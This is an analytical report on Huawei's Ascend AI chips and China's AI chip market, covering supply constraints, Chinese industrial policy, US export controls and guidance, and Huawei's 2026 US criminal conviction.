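Huawei may have moved ahead since June. Its shipments had risen 86 per cent from a year earlier, while Nvidia's had fallen 44 per cent. Even if Huawei sold fewer chips than Nvidia, it could have supplied more computing power, depending on which models each company sold. Huawei's chips had the computing power of about 460,000 H100s if they were all 910Cs. Nvidia's had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, but 678,000 if they were all H200s.

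Chinese chipmakers' combined share of China's AI chip market has grown considerably. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia had 55 per cent of the market in 2025. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had more than half of the market by July 2026, though Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

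### Other Chinese chipmakers

Chinese companies disagree about which kind of AI chip to make. Moore Threads makes GPUs, which can handle many kinds of calculation. Others prefer custom chips (ASICs), designed for a narrower range of work. Cao (2026), in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*, calls this a central debate in the industry. A custom chip can get more useful work out of each transistor, which helps when advanced wafers are scarce, but it may be poorly suited to the next generation of models.

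In the first half of 2026, AI chips other than GPUs outsold GPUs in China for the first time, by 1.016 million to 991,000, according to IDC. Huawei supplied more than half of the non-GPU chips, and Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin supplied most of the rest.

The November rule has made it harder for Huawei's rivals to produce chips. TSMC has suspended some orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers and is generally steering those designers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. These processes fit far fewer transistors into the same area, so a competitive AI chip made with them would be impractically large.

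A chip designer that switches from TSMC to SMIC must wait for capacity on SMIC's advanced lines and also find high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028, which would leave 25 per cent and 35 per cent for all other buyers. If orders at TSMC stay suspended and SMIC cannot replace them, Huawei's share of the Chinese market could rise even as Chinese companies overall get fewer chips.

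### The platforms' budgets for 2027

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to four unnamed people cited by AsiaOne. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of its budget for buying and renting them. Half of 30 billion yuan is about $2.2 billion, which would buy about 110,000 Ascend 950DTs at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each. That would be about a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

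Huawei will get only part of this money. One of the sources expects Huawei to remain Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier, but Tencent may also buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head's chips. ByteDance will invest more in its own chips while continuing to buy from Huawei and Cambricon. All three companies can therefore avoid depending on Huawei as they once did on Nvidia, as long as a foundry can make the alternative chips.

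The companies have not settled the amounts because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Three of the sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, so some of the money that would have gone to Nvidia may not reach any Chinese chipmaker. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has suggested that the company might eventually build less than its target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. One source expects Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with Tencent's statement that capital spending will stay near its peak.

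Goldman Sachs expects Chinese demand for AI chips to grow greatly, creating a potential market of 4.6 trillion yuan in 2030, with about 70 per cent of demand coming from inference, according to 财新网's *高盛：未来10年中国先进制程芯片供需缺口缩至34%* (2026). The large share from inference would suit Chinese chipmakers, whose products are closer to Nvidia's in inference than in training.

### What Beijing does

The Chinese government influences both what factories make and what companies buy. According to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Beijing was already encouraging companies to use Chinese chips when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. It has since kept most H200s out of the country.

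The rules are stricter for publicly funded projects. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Compliance seems uneven. A year later, Reuters reviewed procurement records and found that some local government ventures and universities still planned to use restricted Nvidia chips.

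Beijing and the provinces also offer money. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, which helps offset the chips' higher power consumption. The third phase of the state's main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, then about $47.5 billion. Goldman Sachs expects capital spending by the Chinese semiconductor industry to reach $82 billion in 2030, according to 中金在线's *高盛：本土化及AI需求驱动中国半导体行业发展* (2026).

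Some of these policies conflict. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. The requirement gives Chinese toolmakers customers and experience, but it could slow the growth of chip production if their machines are less reliable than foreign ones.

The clearest change in November 2026 was in the companies' incentives. Before the rule, a company could follow Beijing's advice at home and still train its best models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Now it has a commercial reason to do what the government had been asking. AsiaOne's sources attribute the new budgets to the US restrictions and do not mention any new instruction from Beijing.

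Chinese chip factories have shown that they can fill their older production lines and raise prices. In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) argues that they still lag in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced chips. In *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, Yu (2026) thinks the shortage of advanced chips could end much sooner than the lag in lithography. China could end the shortage by running many more of the older machines, as long as it can still buy and maintain them.

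### Possible controls on equipment and memory

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would make it harder for China to produce AI chips by pressing allied countries to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands matters most because the Dutch company ASML makes the older lithography machines that SMIC uses. In late November, 香港新聞網 ran a commentary with a headline describing the bill as drawing near and the Dutch as publicly saying no to Washington while in Beijing.

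Controls on chipmaking equipment would limit Huawei's output more directly than controls on finished chips. A lab that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia may order Ascends instead, adding to demand for chips that are already sold out. But if SMIC and CXMT can't get machines, spare parts or repairs, Huawei can make fewer chips.

Epoch AI bases its projections on forecasts that CXMT's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. If capacity would otherwise grow steadily, a freeze at 55,000 would reduce Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM by only about a tenth in 2028, because the chips finished that year come from wafers started between about August 2027 and July 2028. The reduction would be more than a third in 2029. By comparison, stopping all HBM smuggling in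 2026 would have reduced Huawei's output by about 80,000 chips out of 1.5 million.

The existing controls have several gaps. They cover machines from the American company Lam Research that etch vertical connections through silicon, but not those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. They also do not cover the machines Huawei needs for LogicFolding, which bond layers of silicon together. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these bonding machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter.

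New equipment controls would take time to work, because Chinese factories could keep using their existing machines for as long as they could maintain them. Chinese companies could also stockpile equipment while Congress debates the bill, much as they stockpiled HBM in 2024. The controls would bring more business to Chinese toolmakers such as Naura, which unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026. Washington would also have to track who owns each factory, since SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building its own factories and that export controls do not yet cover all of them.

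## Huawei as China's national champion in AI

Huawei designs AI chips, builds the systems around them and is moving into manufacturing, so commentators often call it China's national champion in AI. Economists use "national champion" for a firm that a government favours because it expects the firm to achieve a national industrial aim. The government may offer the firm cheap loans, guaranteed orders or protection from foreign rivals.

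A national champion does not have to be state-owned. South Korea built up Samsung with state-directed credit while the founding family kept control. A champion also does not have to lead its market, and some market leaders, such as Nvidia, were not chosen by any government.

Governments choose champions in industries with high fixed costs, such as chips, because one firm with large orders can spread those costs and learn faster than five small ones. But the champion may become complacent because it expects the government to rescue it, and better rivals may go short of money. France created a national computer champion, CII, in 1966, partly because the United States had refused to sell it a supercomputer for its nuclear programme. CII never caught up with IBM, and in 1976 it merged with a partly American-owned rival.

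### Ren Zhengfei's interview

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's 82-year-old founder and chief executive, told Keith Bradsher and Adam Satariano of The New York Times that the American crackdown had made Huawei "a company of our own country". He predicted that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips. The newspaper published the interview on 26 November as *Trump Tried to Cripple Huawei. Now It Is Central to China's A.I. Push*. According to Stan, Ren asked the reporters to "pass on our thanks" to Trump and to tell the story of the "Trump Corridor", the executives' name for a gilded hallway at Huawei's Shenzhen headquarters.

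The interview took place in October, before the Nvidia scandal and the November rule, so Ren was jokingly thanking Trump for older sanctions. In June, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu had already credited American restrictions with the growth of China's chip industry, according to *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The Times reported that Huawei spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development. Huawei reported spending 179.7 billion yuan in its 2024 accounts, about $27 billion at the current exchange rate. In June 2025 Ren told the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the company spent 180 billion yuan a year, then worth about $25 billion. Most of the apparent increase since then may come from a stronger yuan. The total also covers phones, telephone networks and car software, and Huawei does not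 publish a separate figure for Ascend.

Huawei's accounts also support Ren's remark about "our own country". The company earned about 52 per cent of its revenue in China in 2018, the last full year before the US blacklisted it, and 71 per cent in 2024.

Ren's thanks imply that the sanctions caused Huawei's success in chips, which is much harder to establish. The sanctions cannot explain why Huawei started making AI chips, because it launched Ascend in 2018, before it was blacklisted. In an essay for Time magazine, which the Chinese news site Guancha republished in *华为轮值董事长罕见在美国《时代》杂志刊文* (2026), Xu dates the company's AI research to 2016, before Trump took office. The sanctions may still explain why suppliers and customers later committed to Ascend.

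The prediction about overtaking the United States cannot be checked yet, because the reports of it give no date and do not say whether Ren meant chip performance, output or manufacturing technology. The word "eventually" implies that China is behind. Ren was blunter in the 2025 interview, when he said that Washington exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's individual chips were a generation behind American ones.

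Some coverage claimed more than Ren did. Amprazis (2026), in *Ο ιδρυτής της Huawei ευχαριστεί ειρωνικά τον Trump*, wrote that Huawei now has a complete supply chain in China and can survive without any American technology. Huawei might survive without it, but its supply chain in China is not yet complete. Huawei was still using up its stock of foreign memory in 2026, and its foundry, SMIC, still relies on Dutch lithography machines.

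### Guo Ping and Eric Xu

In September, Guo Ping, the chairman of Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that the company's goal in computing was to become Nvidia. According to a summary of the talk translated by Zhou, Guo said that Huawei's main strength was helping customers build excellent models rather than developing its own. He thought China was behind in computing power, roughly equal in talent and ahead in industrial data.

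Guo sometimes spoke as if Huawei were a national champion. Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says* reports that Guo is confident Huawei can represent China's highest capability. But he also advised the recruits not to dwell on grand narratives, said Huawei's own abilities mattered more than outside pressure, and ruled out expanding into new businesses.

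Unlike Nvidia, which leaves most of the cloud business to its customers, Huawei runs a large cloud service and develops its own AI models, called Pangu. If Huawei follows Guo's strategy, Pangu will matter less, but the company will still compete with many of the companies it wants as chip customers.

Eric Xu told journalists on 17 September, during Huawei's annual conference, that the move towards Chinese-made chips was irreversible. According to 香港新聞網, he argued that an industrial country of 1.4 billion people would not let others decide whether it could obtain essential products. He also admitted that Chinese chips did not yet meet everyone's expectations.

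According to the same article, Xu said that China already fully controls its chip supply chain and that supplies are sufficient. This is hard to believe, because Xu told the same journalists that Huawei could not make nearly enough Ascends for China. An earlier account, 凤凰网's *华为徐直军：昇腾950超节点国内都不够用 没计划全面出海* (2026), describes self-sufficiency as a goal Xu expects China to reach one day, which fits the other evidence better.

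A journalist also asked Xu about calls from leading American developers to slow AI down. Xu replied that Chinese developers might not yet perceive the risks that American labs saw, because they had less computing power, and might need to "speed up their pace" until they could. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, notes that Xu also called for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agreed that American labs may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. But Chinese labs could also learn about the dangers from published American research, so this is not a reason for them to hurry. Huawei has a commercial interest in Xu's advice, because labs that speed up need more chips.

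Huawei could not soon supply enough chips to build a 256,000-chip cluster for each of China's leading AI labs. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, expects China to have six or seven such labs within two years, all trying to train models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters. He said Huawei had chosen that cluster size with such models in mind, according to the transcript in 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). One cluster for each lab would take 1.5 million to 1.8 million chips, about five times the number of Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's current training chip, that Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026.

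Xu nevertheless expects developers to train many models on the 950DT from 2027. Wallstreetcn reported that Xu told the journalists this would depend more on how many chips Huawei could deliver than on its efforts to persuade developers.

### Who owns Huawei

Huawei is a private, unlisted company. Ren owns less than 1 per cent of its parent company, and a trade union committee holds the rest for more than 150,000 current and former employees. In the Time essay, Xu writes that nearly every eligible employee can receive shares, though the company decides who is eligible.

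The academics Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke disputed this description in *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019). They argued that employees have only a contractual right to a share of the profits, and that the union committee is the legal owner. Chinese unions belong to an official federation under the Communist Party. If Huawei's union works like the others, they reasoned, the company may be effectively state-owned. Huawei answered that the union is merely a legal vehicle, and that employee shareholders elect representatives, who choose the board. Balding and Clarke did not show that the federation had ever used its position to direct the company.

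Huawei can be a national champion whichever account of its ownership is correct. The state can influence a private company through loans, orders and permits, and Huawei's leaders have good commercial reasons to share Beijing's goals for chips.

### What the state has given Huawei

Estimates of state support for Huawei vary widely because they count different things. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal calculated that the company had received as much as $75 billion over about 25 years. Some $46 billion of this was loans and credit lines from state lenders, $25 billion was tax savings, and the rest was grants and cheap land. Huawei said the support it received was small and no different from what other companies got.

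The $75 billion overstates the subsidy because it includes loans that Huawei or its customers have to repay. The subsidy in a loan is the difference between its interest rate and the rate a commercial bank would charge. If that difference were three percentage points, the subsidy on $46 billion of fully used credit would be about $1.4 billion a year.

Huawei reported 6.55 billion yuan of direct government grants in 2022, equal to about 4 per cent of its research and development spending that year. It therefore pays for most of its research from its own business, although some of its revenue comes from state-owned customers such as China Telecom.

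State support for Huawei's factories may be much larger, but the evidence is weaker. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, that Huawei was secretly assembling a network of chip factories with about $30 billion of state funding. The group represents Huawei's competitors, and outsiders cannot check the figure because neither Huawei nor the Chinese authorities have published accounts for such a network.

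The state has also helped Huawei in ways that do not appear as subsidies. In 2020, when sanctions had cut off its supply of phone chips, Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, to a group of buyers that included a company owned by the Shenzhen government. The sale gave Huawei cash and allowed Honor to buy foreign chips again.

Fortune (2025) describes Huawei as being at the forefront of China's drive for self-sufficiency, and says China increased its funding for that drive after the US controls. In *Backfire*, a report for the Washington think tank ITIF, Balbontin (2025) argues that the US government underestimated both Beijing's support for Huawei and the company's ability to replace American parts. If so, some of the recovery that Ren credits to Trump was due to Chinese public funding.

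### Huawei and its suppliers

Huawei's best claim to being China's national champion in AI is its work with other companies. A new maker of chipmaking machines has to test them on a real production line, but a foundry loses money whenever an unproven machine ruins wafers. A large customer can reduce this risk by investing in the toolmaker, lending it engineers and promising to buy the resulting chips.

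Huawei's investment company, Hubble, set up in 2019, has bought stakes in dozens of Chinese chip suppliers. In 2023 Bloomberg described a group of chip companies linked to Huawei, including the toolmaker SiCarrier, that had backing from a Shenzhen city investment fund. FACTA's *AI半導体量産に走る「ファーウェイ」／28年までに内製化70％の国家戦略* (2026) reports that Huawei is using subsidiaries and affiliates to bring the whole supply chain in-house.

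The national target is 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028, according to the Japanese magazine's headline. Ren reportedly told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that Huawei was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards that target. China was still far from reaching it in the first half of 2026, when its self-sufficiency in chips was about 30 per cent, according to industry ministry data cited by 香港新聞網. That figure covers all kinds of chips, so China could raise it considerably by increasing production of simple chips, without making any more AI chips.

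Alan Fan of Huawei said in a radio interview broadcast by WUGA (2026) that the company's success would be a sign that the Chinese supply chain was "robust and independent". But Huawei also competes for that supply chain's limited output. Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, has acknowledged that China cannot make enough advanced chips for both phones and AI, according to 虎嗅网.

### Reluctant customers and other suppliers

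Many of Huawei's largest potential customers are also its competitors. Alibaba and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud services, so buying its Ascend chips helps fund a rival and gives it some idea of their plans. Huawei may also supply its own cloud first when chips are scarce.

Rising prices give them another reason to look elsewhere. By October, quotes for the 950DT had risen 20 to 50 per cent in two months, and the 950PR, the cheaper inference chip, had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 (about $12,000). 虎嗅网 attributes the increases mainly to the cost of high-bandwidth memory and notes that Cambricon adjusted its prices too. The increases are therefore weak evidence that Huawei is exploiting its position, though a buyer with only one supplier would have had little choice but to pay.

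The large platforms are avoiding that position by designing their own chips and buying from several companies. ByteDance, for example, also buys processors from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese designer.

Beijing seems to want more than one supplier of AI chips. In 2019 the science ministry named Huawei one of its AI "open innovation platforms", responsible for basic software and hardware, but 14 other companies had the same status in other fields. When the government first put Chinese AI chips on an official procurement list in 2025, it included Cambricon's as well as Huawei's, according to the Financial Times. That December, two more chip designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, sold shares on Shanghai's technology exchange after regulators quickly approved their listings.

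Having several suppliers limits the damage if one design fails and makes it harder for Huawei to raise prices. But each additional supplier needs scarce wafers and memory. If Huawei takes most of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory, as Epoch AI assumes, its rivals may still be unable to make many chips, even with good designs, public listings and a place on the procurement list.

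## Huawei's legal position in the United States

Huawei has three separate legal problems in the United States, which news reports often confuse. It has been on the Entity List, the US export blacklist, since 2019. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips may break US export rules. On 24 November 2026, a jury in Brooklyn convicted the company of fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The Entity List has affected Ascend far more than the warning or the verdict, because it cut Huawei off from the foundry that made the chips.

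### The Entity List

Suppliers need a licence to send goods that are subject to US export regulations to an organisation on the Entity List. BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the list in May 2019, with a presumption that it would refuse licences.

A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the list by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. To add a company, the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it is acting against US national security or foreign policy, a far lower standard than a criminal court requires. In Huawei's case, the officials cited national security and alleged criminal conduct, according to the Washington Examiner's *Huawei fraud trial set to begin over Iran dealings*. The criminal allegations came from the Brooklyn case, then at an early stage.

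At first the listing did not stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips, including the Ascend 910, because TSMC judged that they were exempt under the *de minimis* rule.

BIS closed this gap in May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule. Foundries now needed a licence to supply Huawei-designed chips made with certain American equipment or software, which every advanced foundry used. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries by mid-September, when a grace period ended. In August 2020 BIS extended the rule again to cover chips designed by other companies, because Huawei could otherwise have bought finished processors from a designer such as Taiwan's MediaTek.

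After the ban, Huawei had to rely on its stock of TSMC chips and on SMIC. In 2024 it got around the ban for a time by buying TSMC wafers through shell companies. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a US penalty of $1 billion or more over chips that ended up in an Ascend processor.

Huawei's Entity List restrictions on Ascend now overlap with later controls. If BIS removed Huawei from the list, TSMC would still need a licence to make advanced Ascend chips for it, because the rules that began in October 2022 cover powerful AI chips for any Chinese company. Huawei's phone business would gain more, since those rules don't cover most phone chips.

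### The 2025 guidance on using Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 BIS said in a press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It soon replaced this with a milder warning to industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. In the guidance itself, BIS was more cautious than in the original press release, describing a likely violation and telling companies how to check for one.

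BIS based its argument on the 2020 rule. SMIC uses American technology, so it needs a US licence to deliver chips that Huawei designed, even if the chips never leave China. BIS presumes that SMIC has no such licence. A separate provision, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, transport, service or use an item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in supplying it. A company that knowingly uses an Ascend chip could therefore be breaking US law even if it had no part in making or exporting the chip.

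The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but its reasoning applies to any Chinese chip powerful enough to fall under the main US control on AI chips. One threshold for that control is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The newer Ascend 950DT performs 547 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 547 × 16, or 8,752, well above the threshold.

A Malaysian company that wanted to buy a thousand 910Cs would have to ask its supplier for proof of two US authorisations. One would cover Huawei's transfer of the chip's production technology to SMIC, and the other would cover SMIC's delivery of the finished chips. Huawei almost certainly could not provide either. The company could still buy the chips, but it would risk fines, criminal charges or the loss of access to American goods. The guidance makes one exception, for people who obtain a chip solely to test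 or analyse it.

BIS guidance cannot create new offences. In court, the government would have to prove that someone had broken the rules in supplying the particular chips and that the buyer knew it. But the guidance makes it harder for a buyer to claim not to have known.

Within a week, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Ascend servers, with 3,000 chips by 2026. The minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later without explanation. The withdrawal showed how sensitive the subject had become, even though Washington had not punished anyone. Companies in Malaysia now have another reason for caution, because the November rule requires them to get US licences to import Nvidia chips.

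Complying with the guidance is also risky, because China's commerce ministry warned in May 2025 that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, could be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A multinational that publicly cited the guidance as its reason for refusing Ascend chips could therefore face trouble in China, but one that cited price or software probably would not.

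The guidance still appears to be in force. It has no expiry date, and General Prohibition 10 would apply even if BIS withdrew the guidance. But the US government does not seem to apply it strictly inside China. In 2026 it approved ByteDance and Tencent as buyers of Nvidia's H200, even though both also buy from Huawei. Huawei has probably lost few foreign sales because of the guidance so far, since it cannot meet demand at home. The guidance could matter more if Huawei has spare chips to sell in markets such as South Korea, which it plans to enter.

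The guidance is less clear about foreigners who use Ascend over a network. A developer in Germany who sends questions to a DeepSeek model may get answers from an Ascend chip in China without knowing it. General Prohibition 10 covers "use", but BIS has not explained whether that includes buying a model's answers. The developer would also have a good defence, because DeepSeek's customers normally cannot see which chip handled a request.

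### The charges in Brooklyn

US prosecutors secretly charged Huawei in 2018 and announced the case in early 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) added racketeering and trade-secret charges in a new indictment in February 2020. Huawei tried to have most of the case dismissed, but Judge Ann Donnelly refused in 2025, according to Techstrong.it. The indictment then had 16 counts, and the jury eventually decided 12.

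Much of the case concerned Skycom, a Hong Kong company that did business in Iran. Prosecutors said Huawei controlled Skycom and lied about this to banks, including HSBC. In the 2025 ruling, Donnelly said Skycom had "operated as Huawei’s Iranian subsidiary" and linked it to more than $100 million of transfers through the US financial system. The lies mattered because a bank that handles dollars for business in Iran can itself violate US sanctions. At trial, the defence argued that the banks had known about the Iranian business, according to The Dispute Index's *Huawei's US conviction* (2026).

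Prosecutors also accused Huawei of helping the Iranian government monitor its people. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese tech giant Huawei convicted in US over Iran sanctions, espionage, fraud* describes surveillance cameras and technology for censoring the internet. The equipment allegedly helped the authorities track protesters during the 2009 demonstrations. Huawei also faced allegations that it lied about its dealings in North Korea.

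The trade-secret charges covered several incidents over two decades, none of which involved AI chips. *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) names the victims as Cisco, Motorola Solutions, T-Mobile, Quintel USA and Fujitsu. According to prosecutors, Huawei sold routers containing a competitor's source code, someone working for the company secretly photographed the circuits of a rival's device at a Chicago trade show, and an employee removed a robotic arm from another company's laboratory to measure it.

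Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, told the jury that much of the allegedly stolen material was already public. The defence said prosecutors had portrayed the misconduct of a few people in a company of more than 200,000 as a grand conspiracy. Heberlig pointed out that after the copied Cisco code came to light, Huawei had recalled the routers it had sold in the United States.

### The verdict and the reactions

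The trial lasted 11 weeks and the jury deliberated for four days (Davis, 2026, *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*). Prosecutors called more than 60 witnesses and the defence called 15 (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). The jury convicted Huawei on 10 of the 12 counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud, violations of the law behind US sanctions, and conspiracies to steal trade secrets, launder money and defraud the United States. It also convicted three subsidiaries: Huawei Device, Huawei Device USA and Futurewei, an American research company.

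The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge. To prove racketeering conspiracy, prosecutors generally have to show that the defendant agreed to take part in running an organisation through a pattern of crimes. Huawei's acquittal on that charge is therefore consistent with its conviction for many of the underlying crimes.

Both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026) quotes an official saying Huawei had built its global empire "on a foundation of fraud, theft, and deception". That is close to the racketeering theory the jury rejected. Huawei said the acquittal confirmed that the racketeering allegations had no factual basis, but an acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove the charge beyond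 reasonable doubt. Some headlines mentioned espionage, although the jury did not convict Huawei of spying for China.

Huawei said in its statement that the five trade-secret disputes were civil matters that had already been resolved, and that no court had ever found that it stole intellectual property deliberately or ordered it to pay damages for stealing trade secrets. This is carefully worded, because a Seattle jury found in 2017 that Huawei had misappropriated T-Mobile's trade secrets concerning the robotic arm. The jury did not find that Huawei had acted wilfully and maliciously, and it awarded T-Mobile $4.8 million for breach of contract but nothing for the trade secrets.

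After Huawei's conviction, China said it "firmly opposes the US suppressing and containing Chinese enterprises", according to AFP's *Beijing slams US for 'suppressing' Chinese firms after Huawei conviction* (2026). The verdict came a week after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, but China's published response did not threaten specific retaliation.

### The possible penalties

Donnelly is due to sentence Huawei on 14 September 2027. No individual was on trial, so nobody will go to prison. The company could have to pay fines, give up the proceeds of its crimes and compensate its victims. Sisak and Neumeister report that the total could reach billions of dollars.

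The standard maximum fine for most of these crimes is no more than a few million dollars per count. Federal law also allows a fine of up to twice what the defendant gained or the victims lost, which could be much larger. Huawei will probably dispute any large estimate of its gain. It could also cite a 2012 Supreme Court ruling that a jury must find the facts that raise a maximum criminal fine. That ruling does not apply to forfeiture of the proceeds.

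In 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed to plead guilty and pay up to $1.19 billion for illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea, including about $430 million in criminal fines and forfeitures, according to *ZTE Agrees to Pay up to $1.19 Billion for Violating U.S. Sanctions* (2017). If Huawei's criminal penalty were ten times as large, it would be $4.3 billion, or about 3.4 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue of 880.9 billion yuan ($126 billion) and about half of its 2024 profit of 62.6 billion yuan. A penalty of that size would hurt Huawei but not threaten its survival.

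Losing American supplies hurt ZTE much more than the fine. In April 2018 BIS banned ZTE from buying American goods for breaking the settlement, and within weeks the company had stopped its main operations. The ban ended in July, after Trump intervened and ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion. Huawei has already operated under similar restrictions for years.

### What the verdict changes for Ascend

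Huawei can continue to design, make and sell Ascend chips in China because it does not need an American court's permission to do so. A penalty could leave it less money for research, but Ascend chips are in short supply because memory and factory capacity are scarce, which money alone cannot quickly fix.

Because Huawei was convicted of violating the sanctions law, BIS can now deny it export privileges for up to ten years. Such an order would add little to the restrictions on Ascend, because exports to Huawei already need licences under the Entity List, and BIS usually refuses them. The verdict also makes it politically harder to take Huawei off the list. The jury rejected the obstruction charge, one of the original reasons for the listing, but convicted the company on the sanctions charges.

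Banking is a more serious indirect risk. Most international dollar payments pass through American banks, and the jury found that Huawei deceived banks to keep its access to the financial system. Some banks may ask for more information or stop serving the company, though the conviction does not require them to. The Treasury could cut Huawei off from dollar banking almost completely by adding the company to its main sanctions list, but it could have done so without a conviction. The Ascend business would be less exposed than Huawei's foreign telecoms business because Ascend customers are mostly Chinese and can pay in yuan.

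Foreign governments may also hesitate to buy from a convicted company. Some procurement rules exclude bidders convicted of fraud or money laundering. These rules often apply only once the conviction is final, however, and may not cover foreign judgments. The 2025 guidance affects private buyers of Ascend chips more directly because it concerns the chips themselves.

Dexter Tiff Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects the verdict to have little effect on Huawei and thinks it could strengthen Beijing's resolve to support the company (Ganglani, 2026, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*). Little effect is more likely, since Beijing already had strong reasons to support Huawei and any new help would be hard to attribute to the verdict.

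The case could also end in a political deal. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief and Ren's daughter, after a 2021 agreement that coincided with China's release of two Canadians. Without a deal, Huawei plans to appeal. Defendants normally can't appeal until they are sentenced, so the appeal will probably continue into 2028, when Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970.

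## Do the restrictions strengthen China's chip industry?

Most of the experts whom AFP and other outlets quoted in November 2026 made only part of the case that US restrictions strengthen China's chip industry. Together, their statements form an argument with five premises:

1. The restrictions reduce Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips.
2. The companies buy Chinese chips instead.
3. Their orders bring Chinese chipmakers money, engineers and better software, which lead to better chips.
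4. Chinese chips would have improved more slowly without the restrictions.
5. China's long-run gain outweighs its loss in the meantime.

Someone who accepts the first four can still support the restrictions. Washington might accept sending customers to Huawei if the restrictions left Chinese labs with much less computing power for the next few years. To show that the restrictions are a mistake, critics also have to show that China gains more from them than it loses.

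### Who makes the argument

Jensen Huang comes closest to holding all five premises. In remarks prepared for the House on 1 December, he said restrictions could give Huawei a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became the leading supplier. In May 2025, he had told investors that export restrictions had already strengthened Chinese competitors and weakened American companies.

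Huang was more cautious in public two days later. He told the Senate that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He did not mention Huawei in the statement, and he added that the government sets policy.

ITIF, a Washington think tank, studied Huawei's recovery from earlier sanctions and reached a conclusion similar to Huang's. Other researchers support only parts of the argument. Shan and Patel, for example, think DeepSeek's engineers are improving Huawei's software, but they do not argue that US restrictions are a mistake.

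Chinese analysts also tend to accept only some of the premises. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who advises China's foreign ministry, told Ng that some people in China want to keep buying American chips and others want to focus on domestic ones. Wu thinks tighter controls would strengthen the second group and benefit Chinese chipmakers. But Wu also said China would develop its own chips whatever Washington did, which weakens the premise that the restrictions were the cause. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University expects more investment in domestic chips but does not think China can match Nvidia, TSMC or SK Hynix in the short term.

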